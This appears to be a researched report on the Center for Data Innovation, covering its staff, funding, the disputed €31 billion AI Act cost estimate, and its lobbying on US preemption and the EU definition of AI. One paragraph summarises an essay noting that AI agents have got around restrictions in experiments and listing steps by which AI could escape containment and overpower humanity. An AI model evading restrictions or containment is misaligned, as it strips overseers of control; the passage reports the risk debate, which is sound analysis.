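# The Center for Data Innovation: Its Influence and Reception in US and EU Policy

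## What the Center is and how its influence can be judged

The Center for Data Innovation ("the Center") is a think tank on data and artificial intelligence (AI) policy. It belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a nonprofit research institute in Washington. It argues for light regulation of data and AI in both the United States and the European Union. It publishes reports and regular short commentary, responds to government consultations and holds events. Its most repeated claim is a 2021 estimate that the EU's planned AI law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years.

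### Origins and staff

ITIF opened the Center in July 2013, when technology policy debates were about "big data" rather than AI. According to ITIF's *New Policy Research Center to Focus on Data Innovation* (2013), its purpose was to educate policymakers about the economic and social benefits of data. Its first director was Daniel Castro, a former analyst at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office. He said governments needed "data literate" policymakers. The Center's modest early projects were a study of how data was changing American communities, a free weekly newsletter, and Data Innovation Day, an annual event ITIF had started that year with about 60 organisations. A Brussels programme followed in November 2015 under Paul MacDonnell. Robert Atkinson, ITIF's founder and its president at the time, attributed the expansion to Europe's "outsized influence on data policy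 around the world" (ITIF, 2015).

ITIF dates from 2006 and lists the Center as one of its eight policy centres, alongside others on clean energy, competition and the life sciences. The centres share ITIF's beliefs. ITIF holds that innovation is "almost always a force for good" and that growth is usually strongest when companies, including large ones, compete under few restrictions. It also wants governments to fund research and skills and to adopt new technology themselves, which separates it from think tanks that want the state out of the economy altogether.

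Castro has been the Center's public face throughout, and he became president of ITIF on 4 May 2026. It is slightly unclear whether he still directs the Center. In announcing the succession, ITIF (2026) said he had "previously served" as the Center's director, but ITIF's *Daniel Castro* profile still listed him in the post in late November.

The Center for Data Innovation has a small staff, which its *About the Center* page placed in Washington, London and Brussels in January 2026. By late November, ITIF's *Center for Data Innovation* page listed three people: Castro, research assistant David Kertai, and Michelle Lopes Maldonado, the associate director of AI policy. Maldonado joined on 1 June from the Virginia House of Delegates, where she founded and chaired the legislature's technology caucus (ITIF, 2026). ITIF's *Hodan Omaar* profile by then listed Omaar, a senior policy manager who worked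 on AI and was still publishing in April, as "former" staff. Patrick Grady writes much of the current work on Europe but is not on the Center's staff list. ITIF's *Patrick Grady* profile gives his title as ITIF's Head of European Tech, and his earlier jobs include running the technology practice of a Brussels public affairs consultancy.

The Center and its parent share a leader, some authors and some publications, so it is often hard to tell which of them deserves credit or blame for a piece of work.

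### What it produces and what it argues

The Center publishes a lot for its size. ITIF's *Center for Data Innovation Blog* carried ten commentaries between 7 September and 2 December 2026, on subjects from data centres and labour statistics to fraud by and against AI shopping agents. Longer reports appear less often. In one from March 2026, summarised in ITIF's *Data Innovation* listing, the Center urges lawmakers to regulate the outputs of AI systems rather than the public data that developers train them on. The same month, Castro wrote to a Maryland Senate committee to oppose a state bill, Senate Bill 889. The Center also makes submissions to EU institutions. In March 2023 it sent the European Commission suggested changes to the indicators the EU uses to track its 2030 digital targets.

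The Center's events are mostly panels for a Washington policy audience. In January 2026 the Center and a partner organisation, The Dialogue, held an official preparatory event, sponsored by Google, for that year's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Castro also speaks at other groups' events, including a Capitol Hill conference on AI and cybersecurity that the Lexington Institute, another think tank, hosted in July 2026. The Center also runs a discussion group, long known as the AI Policy Network. Castro's *AI Policy Working Group* describes the group's successor, "Ground Truth for AI Policy", as a monthly, invitation-only meeting where a researcher or engineer explains one technical idea before general discussion. Speakers in 2025 included Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI on open-source trends and Konstantin Pilz of the RAND research institute on AI supercomputers.

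ITIF states the general position in the summary of one of the Center's featured reports, writing that of people's concerns about AI, "a few require regulations addressing AI specifically, but most do not." The Center acknowledges that AI is risky. In the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026), Castro accepts that AI can help people commit fraud and cyberattacks, and that AI agents have found ways around restrictions in controlled settings. He writes that these risks call for serious investment in security, testing, monitoring and accountability.

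Castro opposes slowing AI development. His essay responds to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, and Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Castro argues that nobody has an empirical basis for such a number. For AI to destroy humanity, systems would have to become far more capable, acquire aims that conflict with human interests, gain autonomy and resources, escape detection or containment, and then overcome every remaining obstacle. He says researchers have shown some of these steps in experiments, but there is little evidence that all of them will happen. He adds that more capable AI gives researchers better tools for finding flaws and testing safeguards, so a slowdown would also hinder safety work. The lack of a track record undermines low estimates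 as much as high ones, but Castro does not offer a low estimate. He treats the uncertainty as a reason for more research.

In American politics, the Center openly sides with members of Congress from both parties who want faster AI adoption. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) calls these members "pragmatic" and contrasts them with an alliance of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who want to rein in large technology companies and the pace of AI. The Center is part of a wider pro-innovation coalition, a loose group of think tanks, trade associations and politicians who oppose broad AI regulation because they believe it slows growth.

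The Center's tone on Europe is sharper. On 2 December 2026 it called on the EU to pause new AI regulations altogether. Grady's *Europe Should Double Down on Its Open-Source AI Bet* (2026), which the Center published two months earlier, is more constructive. It argues that Europe is unlikely to win the race for the most powerful closed models, partly because its own rules make it harder for companies to reach the necessary scale, and that Europe should instead lead in open models, whose parameters anyone can download and adapt.

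### What it discloses about its money

The Center's page describes its supporters as "a diverse range of corporations, charitable foundations, and individual contributors" but does not name them. The names are on the *Our Supporters* page of its parent, ITIF, which lists everyone who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year: 55 companies and trade associations, five foundations and one entry that reads "Anonymous". The list includes most of the large American technology companies, among them Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, as well as Anthropic. Drug makers, telephone and cable companies, film studios and railways make up much of the rest.

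The list gives no amounts, so a donor of $11,000 looks the same as a donor of $1 million. It also does not divide the money among ITIF's centres, so it does not show how much of the Center's budget comes from companies that would be bound by the AI rules the Center writes about. ITIF links to its annual tax returns, but the public version gives totals and omits donors' names. ITIF also points to a transparency seal from Candid and three out of four stars from Charity Navigator, two organisations that rate American charities. Those ratings apply to ITIF as a whole and do not show how the Center is funded. Critics have complained that the Center left funding undisclosed, a dispute that is partly about what it should have told readers in Brussels.

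The donor list also does not predict every position the Center takes. In his September essay, Castro argues against the chief executive of Anthropic, an ITIF donor, who had called on companies to "pace the frontier". He also argues against Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, a part of Alphabet, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX is on the list; both had voiced support for slowing down. This is one case, and companies' lobbying may well differ from what their leaders say in public, but it is evidence against the view that the Center repeats whatever its funders say.

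### How the AI Act sorts systems

Much of the Center's European work concerns the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which came into force in August 2024. The Act regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. It bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring and systems that manipulate people into harming themselves. Most of its duties concern high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. Others serve purposes that the Act lists, including hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and border control. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, design it so that a person can oversee it, and show that it conforms to the rules before selling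 it. Lighter transparency rules cover systems such as chatbots, whose providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine. Most software that uses AI falls into none of these groups and gets almost no new obligations. During the negotiations, legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful.

The Act's burden therefore depends on its definition of AI, which determines what the Act covers, and on its list of high-risk uses. A small change to either can bring thousands of products in or leave them out, and any estimate of the Act's total cost depends on how many systems the estimator classifies as high-risk. The Center challenged the definition early, in February 2023, when Grady argued that its breadth penalised technologies that pose no new risk.

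### Access, uptake and effect

The Center calls itself "the leading think tank" on data, technology and public policy but cites no ranking. ITIF (2025) bases ITIF's claim to be the world's top-ranked think tank in science and technology policy on the University of Pennsylvania's Global Go To Think Tank Index, and links to the 2020 edition. People in the field nominated and ranked the institutes in that index, so it measured reputation among peers. The ranking is also several years old and applies to ITIF as a whole. The Center still introduces Castro as one of FedScoop's "top 25 most influential people under 40 in government and tech". Silicon Flatirons' *Daniel Castro* profile dates that listing, by a trade news site, to 2013. Such lists also reflect reputation, and are evidence that people in Washington know who he is.

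Being well known is some way from changing a law, and accounts of think tanks often run the two together. It helps to keep three things apart:

- **Access** means that officials invite an organisation, appoint its people or hear it out. Castro's testimony before Congress is access, and so is his appointment in 2015 to an advisory council on data at the US Commerce Department.
- **Uptake** means that others quote or reuse its work. A newspaper that prints the Center's figure has taken it up, and so has a politician who repeats it in a debate, whether or not the figure is sound.
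- **Effect** means that a law or decision differs from what it would have been without the organisation's work.

Access and uptake can be checked in public records, such as witness lists and footnotes. Measuring effect requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the group. The usual substitute is to check whether the group got what it asked for, which political scientists call preference attainment, but this is weak evidence of effect. Suppose a think tank makes forty recommendations in ten years, and lawmakers adopt ten that they would have adopted anyway. The think tank had no effect on those ten laws, but it will look very influential if it publishes only the recommendations that match them.

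One group's influence is harder to judge when many groups want the same thing. Suppose twenty organisations ask a parliament to narrow a definition, and parliament narrows it. One of them may have supplied the argument that moved the vote, or the drafters may have made up their minds before any of the letters arrived. The number of requests may also have persuaded parliament, and if nineteen would have worked as well as twenty, no single organisation made a difference, although together they changed the law. In each case, the public record would show only the requests and then a law that grants them. The Center is usually in this position, because companies and trade associations that want lighter AI rules, including several of ITIF's donors, lobby for them in their own names and with far more staff.

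A think tank may also be associated with a successful policy without having caused its success. Officials tend to invite people whose views already suit them, and advocates choose causes they think they can win.

Some evidence can still overcome these problems. It helps if the Center was the first to ask for a policy, or asked for one nobody else wanted. Stronger evidence would be wording peculiar to the Center in a legal text, or an official who changed course and named the Center's work as the reason. ITIF's list of its own achievements mostly lacks such evidence. ITIF credits the Center with two results, a 2019 law on open government data that "reflected" the Center's call for legislation and an executive order on AI "reflecting" its advocacy. In both cases, the wording describes a match but leaves the cause open. According to his profile, Castro had "a key role in advancing" the open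 data law, which is a claim about cause and needs a different kind of evidence. The easiest item on the list to check concerns ITIF rather than the Center. ITIF writes that a court in New Delhi relied heavily on its research in a judgment on blocking pirate websites. The judgment is a public document, so sceptics can look for the citation.

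## The €31 billion estimate of the AI Act's cost

On 25 July 2021, three months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the Center published *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* In it, Benjamin Mueller, then a senior policy analyst at the Center, estimated that the law would cost €31 billion over five years and predicted that investment in AI would fall by almost 20 percent. Mueller had a doctorate in international relations and had been chief of staff at a financial technology company in London.

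Mueller's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, put the cost of compliance for European businesses at €10.9 billion a year by 2025. A small business with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, or about 40 percent of its profits, which implies a profit margin of about 10 percent. The €31 billion total excluded what ITIF called "unquantifiable costs", such as investors avoiding European start-ups and founders moving abroad, so by Mueller's account the true cost would be higher.

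### Where the 17 percent comes from

Mueller based his estimate on existing cost data. The cost rate behind his total came from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the Commission had ordered from CEPS, a research institute in Brussels, and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone. Mueller called his source the Commission's impact assessment, but that is a separate document, the official estimate of what a proposed law will cost and achieve.

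Renda and colleagues estimated how many hours of work each of the Act's duties would take and multiplied the hours by a standard wage. They did this for an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. The European Commission reprinted the results in its impact assessment:

- €2,763 for the duties on data
- €4,390 for documentation
- €3,627 for information to users
- €7,764 for human oversight
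- €10,733 for robustness and accuracy

Together these come to €29,277, or 17 percent of €170,000. A firm would pay that much only if it was not already doing any of these things.

The European Commission started from the same five amounts but arrived at a much lower rate. It excluded robustness and accuracy, because a firm has to make its product work anyway, and human oversight, because that cost falls mostly on the customer. This left about €10,000. The Commission then subtracted roughly a third as the business-as-usual factor, the share of the requirements that firms would meet without a law. The result was €6,000 to €7,000 per system, which it put at roughly 4 or 5 percent of development costs. This rate gives about €3 billion when applied to all AI investment in 2025, using the top of a forecast range of €30 billion to €65 billion. The Commission expected only 5 to 15 percent of applications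 to be high-risk, so its final estimate for 2025 was €100 million to €500 million, plus about €100 million for checking that systems comply.

Mueller kept the full 17 percent. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) quotes page 7 of his report, where he wrote that the Act would cause "an additional 17% of overhead on all AI spending". CEPS inferred that he had multiplied 17 percent by the highest forecast of all AI investment between 2021 and 2025. His figures are consistent with this, since dividing his €10.9 billion for 2025 by 0.17 gives €64 billion, almost exactly the top of the Commission's range for that year. Dividing the five-year total by 0.17 gives about €182 billion of AI spending.

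### What the total left out

CEPS published its rebuttal on 24 September 2021 and called the €31 billion figure a gross exaggeration. Its main objections were that Mueller had applied the cost to all AI systems and had left out the business-as-usual factor. The Act's main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the CEPS study assumed to be 10 percent of the total. A Commission official had already raised both objections with Tech Monitor, a trade publication.

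The table below shows the missing steps. Mueller published only the figure in the top row. The others are derived either from his total or by adding up the yearly estimates in the original study.

| Spending that bears the cost | Cost, 2021–25 | Derivation |
|---|---|---|
| All AI spending, about €182 billion | €31 billion | Mueller's total |
| 35 percent of it, the share Mueller defended | €10.9 billion | 0.35 × €31 billion |
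| 10 percent of it, the share CEPS assumed | €3.1 billion | 0.10 × €31 billion |
| High-risk systems only, less business as usual | €2.4 billion | Sum of yearly figures from Renda and colleagues |
| The same, plus conformity assessment | €4.4 billion | Sum of yearly figures from Renda and colleagues |

(The €10.9 billion in the second row matches Mueller's annual figure for 2025 only by coincidence.)

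Conformity assessment is how a provider shows that a system meets the rules. Mueller's 17 percent figure did not cover it, so the fairest comparison is with €2.4 billion, and his total is about thirteen times that amount. Even if the comparison includes conformity assessment, his total is seven times too high on the study's assumptions.

Mueller defended his figure in emails to Tech Monitor. He had added up the economic output of the sectors covered by the Act's high-risk list and found that up to 35 percent of the European economy was exposed. He said the Commission had picked 10 percent arbitrarily. He expected the real share to grow because the Act's definitions were vague and regulators could add to the list.

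CEPS and the Commission replied that the Act covers only particular uses within a sector, not the whole sector. In education, for example, the high-risk uses are assessing students and deciding who is admitted. A university's timetabling software would count towards Mueller's 35 percent but face almost none of the Act's duties.

Mueller was right that the official share was uncertain. The European Commission admitted in the impact assessment that it could not estimate costs precisely, because legislators had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses. Firms were still unsure years later. An op-ed from the FII Institute (2026), a foundation based in Riyadh, cites a study in which nearly a third of EU AI start-ups thought the high-risk rules applied to them and another 40 percent did not know. But start-ups' beliefs about their legal position are weak evidence of how much AI spending the law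 covers. Mueller was also defending a different calculation from the one in his report. Even if his 35 percent were correct, the cost would be €10.9 billion over five years, about a third of what he published.

The Commission's official had told Tech Monitor that firms already need accurate and robust products to compete. Mueller answered that, if so, "surely that undermines the need for the law in the first place." The official replied that safety and fundamental rights "cannot be left to the good will of companies". Mueller's point is a reasonable argument about whether the law is worth having, but it does not support his estimate, because a cost that firms would bear anyway is not a cost of the law.

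Overcounting also weakens the forecast that investment would fall by almost 20 percent. Mueller attributed the fall to the deterrent effect of compliance costs but did not show his calculation in the press release. If high-risk systems make up a tenth of AI spending, cancelling all of them would reduce investment by only a tenth. To reach 20 percent, the Act would also have to deter investment in systems that it barely regulates. Sufficiently confusing definitions could do that, but none of the cost figures measure this effect.

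### The €400,000 small firm

Mueller's figure for small firms is closer to the evidence. It comes from one worked example that Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, gave to Renda and colleagues. In the example, a company with 100 employees launches a single medical device. If the company has no quality management system (documented procedures for controlling how it designs and tests its products), setting one up and getting the device assessed would cost between €193,000 and €330,050. Upkeep would cost another €71,400 a year. The higher set-up cost plus one year's upkeep comes to €401,450.

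CEPS objected that its original numbers were different and that Mueller had "probably simply added" the two. He probably had, but Renda and colleagues had also added them, giving €401,450 as the upper end of the first-year cost for a firm of this size.

Mueller's main error was applying the figure to a firm of the wrong size. According to Tech Monitor, he defined a small business as one with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. For a firm with 50 employees, Renda and colleagues estimated first-year costs of €216,000 to €319,000, or €159,000 to €202,000 if it already had a quality management system. The highest estimate would take 32 percent of a €1 million profit in the first year. After that, the firm would pay only for upkeep, about 7 percent of the same profit. Mueller also wrote of firms that "deploy" a high-risk system, but, as CEPS pointed out, only the provider of a system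 needs quality management. A shop that buys hiring software would not have to set up a quality management system.

The Commission's figure for small firms was €6,000 to €7,000, and the cost of quality management accounts for most of the gap between that and the Center's estimate. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), an excerpt from a Wired article, includes Commission staff's explanation that they left this cost out because most companies making AI systems already had quality management in place, and including it would be "misleading". An official told Tech Monitor that a firm with no quality management in place would be a "truly exceptional case".

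Mueller replied that this made matters worse, because the Act would protect established companies if they already had these systems and newcomers did not. He said that if the Commission really thought firms would bear no such costs, it should "put their money where their mouth is" and reimburse them. The Commission pointed to a support programme for new companies that it had adopted alongside the Act.

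Mueller had the stronger argument in this exchange. The Commission's assumption is sensible for makers of medical devices, who have worked under product safety law for years, but much less convincing for a start-up that sells software for marking exams.

There are other reasons to think the official cost estimates were too low. Renda and colleagues used a wage of €32 an hour, which most of the experts at their own workshop said was less than AI specialists earn. The experts also expected testing to cost more than the study assumed, at least in the first years. These objections don't come close to justifying €31 billion, but they make the Commission's figure a poor measure of how far Mueller was wrong.

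*What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, an August 2021 paper by Meeri Haataja and Joanna Bryson, examined both sides. Haataja ran an AI start-up in Finland, and Bryson is a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin. They noted that the Commission had left out some categories of cost its contractors had counted, so readers had to treat the impact assessment and the supporting study as separate sources. The Center, which they called a "high-profile US lobbyist", had apparently missed this. Haataja and Bryson estimated that human oversight would cost a company roughly €13,000 for each high-risk system it used, and they asked the Commission for more detail on its numbers.

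The two sides also disagreed about whether the Act would help the market. The Commission's spokesperson told Tech Monitor that Mueller had ignored the benefits, such as legal certainty and greater public trust. Mueller said there was no evidence that a lack of trust was holding back European AI start-ups. He did not oppose all regulation, but argued that existing EU law already covered discrimination, labour rights and abuse of market power, and that legislators should add to it only if it proved unsuitable. Instead of the Act, he suggested making operators accountable for their algorithms' results.

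### How the figure spread

Reporters were already quoting Mueller before his report came out. On the day the Commission proposed the Act, Fortune (2021) quoted him calling it "a damaging blow" to Europe's ambitions in AI. The magazine described the Center as "indirectly funded by several large U.S. technology companies".

The report got its widest exposure through CNBC's *Europe's proposed A.I. law could cost its economy $36 billion* (2021), published the day after the report's release. CNBC reported the €31 billion, €10.9 billion and €400,000 figures, quoted Mueller at length and quoted no critics. The Commission had not responded in time for publication. CNBC disclosed in the last paragraph that its parent company, NBCUniversal, backed ITIF.

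In the trade press, PYMNTS's *EU's AI Law Will Have 'Chilling' $36B Impact, Study Says* then repeated the total for readers in the payments industry. A week later, the newsletter Last Week in AI (2021) listed CNBC's story first under its top news in *Last Week in AI #127*.

Hostile coverage also spread the numbers. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy with ‘warnings’* (2021) repeated the €31 billion, 20 percent and 40 percent figures, then called them "fuzzy, cherry-picked math". The article did not identify a mistake in the calculation. Its main evidence against the Center was a list of ITIF board members who worked in government affairs or public policy at companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and Google. In this first round of coverage, reporters mentioned the Center's funders more readily than they checked its calculations, but Tech Monitor put the Commission's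 objections to Mueller one by one, and Wired reported the criticism from Haataja and Bryson, which ITIF left out of its excerpt.

On 6 August 2021, twelve days after the report's release, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) told the Commission in a formal submission that the Act "would eat up as much as 17 percent of AI investment in Europe", citing the Center in a footnote. The Chamber also used the €400,000 figure, but credited it to the Commission's own study and described it as the cost of setting up a quality management system. This is a clear case of the Center's work being used in the EU's legislative process, but it was used by an ally with the same aims, and the officials who received the submission had already rejected the number.

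The figures kept circulating after the CEPS rebuttal. In February 2022, about five months later, the World Economic Forum (2022) repeated the 17 percent on "all AI spending" and the 40 percent fall in profits in an article, crediting the Center for both. In 2023 the journal of ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, published *The Potential Impact of the European Commission's Proposed AI Act on SMEs*. The article gives initial costs of up to €400,000 for a firm with up to 100 employees or €10 million in turnover and attributes them to the EU's impact assessment.

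Some of these writers may have got the numbers directly from the study. Like the Center, the legal news service DataGuidance described the study as putting compliance at 17 percent of total AI investment costs.

### The figure in 2026

On 13 March 2026, The Parliament Magazine, which covers EU politics, published *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. Its author, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, is the director general of DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026) asked EU legislators to postpone the Act's deadlines and to move machinery, medical devices and radio equipment to a more flexible part of the law.

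She wrote that compliance could take up to 40 percent of a small firm's profits and reduce AI investment by 20 percent. Both figures match Mueller's, as does the €31 billion in the headline. That number does not appear in the article itself, so an editor may have added it. She does not name the Center or give any other source for the three figures. They most likely come from the Center's report, because all three appear together there, but no source confirms this.

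Her other figures do not produce €31 billion. Citing a DIGITALEUROPE briefing, she put the cost of complying with the Act at €3.3 billion a year, which would come to €16.5 billion over five years. Renda and colleagues give the same €3.3 billion as the compliance cost for the whole world in 2025, and €726 million for Europe. The match may also be a coincidence.

The link is clearer for small firms, because Bonefeld-Dahl cites the 2021 study. She gives initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000 for a company with 50 workers, plus up to €150,000 a year afterwards. Her minimum initial cost is about the same as the study's maximum for a company of that size, €319,000, which already included the first year's upkeep.

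Lobbyists, journalists and business writers have reused the Center's numbers, but no legislator is known to have done so. Bonefeld-Dahl, however, was writing for legislators while they were negotiating changes to the Act that the European Commission had proposed in 2025. The Commission warned that late technical standards and delays in appointing national authorities could significantly raise compliance costs. This complaint is narrower than Mueller's because it concerns how the EU was putting the law into practice. The EU later agreed to postpone some of the high-risk duties, according to *Brussels bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps days before Pope Leo's AI encyclical*, a 2026 news report.

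Nobody can yet check these forecasts against what firms have paid, because the five years covered by Mueller's forecast ended in 2025, before the Act's main high-risk duties applied. Firms may have spent money preparing, but neither his €31 billion nor the €2.4 billion implied by the study could have come due on schedule.

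## Testimony, filings and the laws that followed

The Center's requests to lawmakers are easier to check than its cost forecast because the requests and the laws that followed are public. Its record is mixed. Congress has not passed the kind of broad AI law the Center opposes, but it has declined to stop states from passing their own. EU legislators narrowed the AI Act's definition of AI and later postponed much of the Act. However, the Center had wanted a much narrower definition, and in a 2025 filing it had asked for simpler rules rather than a delay.

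### The 2017 Senate testimony

On 12 December 2017 Castro testified on machine learning and AI before the Senate Commerce subcommittee on communications and technology. Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, chaired the hearing, whose official record is the Senate Commerce Committee's *Digital Decision-Making* (2019). Castro's opening statement, which New published as *Congressional Testimony for “Digital Decision-Making”* on the Center's website, complained that Canada, Japan and China had national AI strategies and the United States did not. He made five recommendations:

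- fund AI research that companies are unlikely to pay for, and coordinate it across agencies
- train more AI researchers, retrain workers and let companies recruit skilled computer scientists from abroad
- review existing regulations for barriers to using AI in transport, health care, education and finance
- release more government datasets and help companies share data
- collect statistics on how businesses adopt AI

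Most items on this list would have the government do more, but Castro wanted restraint on regulation. He favoured sector-specific rules over a general AI law, and penalising companies for tangible harm over penalising them for harmless missteps. He warned senators against copying European rules that give people a right to an explanation, or to human review, when a machine makes a decision about them. He said companies would in many cases deal with problems such as bias on their own.

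The same day, the Center welcomed the FUTURE of AI Act, a bill from Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat. ITIF (2017) quoted Castro calling again for a national strategy. Cantwell must have drafted the bill before Castro spoke, so his testimony cannot have prompted it.

A closer match came seven years later, in December 2024, when a House task force of 24 members, half from each party, delivered 85 recommendations on AI. According to Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026), the task force preferred rules for specific uses, such as doctors treating patients with AI, to a "one-size-fits-all" framework. Castro had told Wicker's subcommittee much the same. But federal agencies already regulated medicines, cars and banks separately, so the task force did not need a think tank's advice to recommend continuing that approach.

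### The case for federal preemption

By 2025 the Center was asking Congress for federal preemption, a more contentious measure in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In ITIF's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025), Castro called the vote "a major setback for U.S. leadership in AI" and urged Congress to try again with a separate bill.

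That November, when preemption's supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, Castro (2025) set out the argument at length in *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong*, which answered 15 objections. He mainly argues that Congress should regulate AI services because companies deliver them across state lines, which makes them interstate commerce. If 50 states wrote conflicting design rules, he says, a developer would have to satisfy all of them with one product, and smaller companies would struggle to do so without the lawyers that Google and Meta could hire. He also argues that many of the harms people fear are already illegal. Discrimination, for example, is against the law whether or not a company uses AI to make its decisions.

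Castro would still let states regulate how people use AI, but would leave its development to Congress. He compares this to cycling, where states make riders wear helmets but do not regulate how manufacturers build bicycles. The distinction is harder to apply than the analogy suggests. A state law requiring employers to check their AI hiring tools for bias, for example, would regulate use, which Castro leaves to the states. But it would also be a protection that applies only when AI is involved, and elsewhere in the same piece he says preemption should remove such state laws.

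Castro's answer on timing is also weak. Opponents ask why Congress should block state laws before it has passed any of its own. He replies that preemption would make everyone negotiate, since advocates of regulation could no longer take their proposals to the friendliest state legislature. That may work on the advocates, but companies want a federal law largely because state laws are a nuisance to them. Once Congress had blocked those laws, companies that prefer few rules could wait. Castro does not promise that a federal standard would be stricter than what states would have passed. "Maybe the federal standard ends up stronger, maybe not," he writes. He argues only that Congress, unlike the states, has to weigh national security and competitiveness.

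### What Congress and the states did

Like the budget bill, the defence bill passed Congress without preemption. On 19 November 2025, civil rights and consumer organisations had written to congressional leaders to oppose its inclusion. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025) lists Wicker among the recipients, because by then he chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine that saw strong arguments for preemption, reported that the Republican representatives Marjorie Taylor Greene, Thomas Massie and Chip Roy regarded it as federal overreach. The Republican senators Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley were also opposed, and Reason judged that a separate bill, which Castro had recommended in July, would fall short of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate.

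The White House was more receptive. Its AI Action Plan had already endorsed a limited form of preemption (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in November 2025 and signed an executive order to that end a month later, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". The request came in a four-page framework that Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* called "thin on details".

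On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had helped lead the House task force, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft Great American AI Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) described it as a text for public comment ahead of a formal bill. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would override state laws for three years, less than a third of the period the Center had supported in 2025.

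Congress has still not preempted state AI laws. In September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the midterm elections was a modest one on electricity costs. Democrats then won both chambers and take control in January. Smith and two co-authors (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the elections, though they think the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight.

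States kept legislating meanwhile, and three passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in November 2026 that New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in July 2026 that the act is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

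All three laws conflict with the Center's position, because they regulate developers and Castro wanted only Congress to do that. But they differ somewhat from the laws he warned about, since they mostly require companies to publish, report and submit to audits, and do not prescribe how to build a model. A company facing two reporting deadlines can satisfy both by meeting the earlier one. Fifty incompatible design rules would be a much bigger problem, but these laws are weak evidence that such rules are coming.

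Congress has also started to consider similar duties. In July 2026, House members introduced a separate bill, taken from the Obernolte–Trahan draft, that would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). If Congress eventually passes preemption, the law may include some of the duties that states wrote first.

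### The Center and its allies

Many other groups made the same case for preemption. Americans for Prosperity (2026) published a joint letter in January signed by the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, the Goldwater Institute, the Mackinac Center and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, among others. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* argues, as Castro does, that large firms can absorb the cost of varied state rules but start-ups cannot. American Innovators Network's *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward* distinguishes the results of AI from its design, much as Castro distinguishes use from development.

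These groups also draw on one another's work. In written testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, Thierer cited an article from the venture capital firm a16z and a paper by Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics. Reason quoted Stout as well.

The Center wants the government to do more than some of these allies would like. Americans for Prosperity and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance campaign for smaller government, but in his November 2026 article on Congress, Castro asked for more federal money for AI safety research and support for CAISSI, the federal centre for AI standards. In the version the Center published, he also asked for a national robotics strategy, help for workers moving into more productive jobs, and protections to make data centre operators pay their fair share of electricity costs. He criticised a memo by Third Way, a centrist think tank, for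 concentrating on safeguards and worker protection and saying too little about how government could speed up adoption. Several of these requests resemble the ones he made in 2017. They are a better place than preemption to look for the Center's own influence, because fewer of its allies are asking for them.

### The definition of AI

The AI Act's definition of AI is the best test of the Center's influence in Brussels, because the Center asked for a specific change a year before legislators made one. The Commission's 2021 draft covered any software that produces outputs such as predictions or decisions for goals that people set, provided its developers used a technique from an attached list. The list had three parts:

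- machine learning
- logic- and knowledge-based methods, such as expert systems
- statistical methods, including Bayesian estimation, search and optimisation

*More Than Meets The AI* (Barczentewicz and Mueller, 2021), a report for the Center, argued that the definition of AI in the draft EU AI Act covered most software, because nearly every program uses logic of some kind and even a simple linear regression is a statistical method. It gave the example of a school that uses a spreadsheet macro to check whether applicants live in its catchment area. Because the macro helps decide who gets a place, the draft would have treated it as a high-risk AI system.

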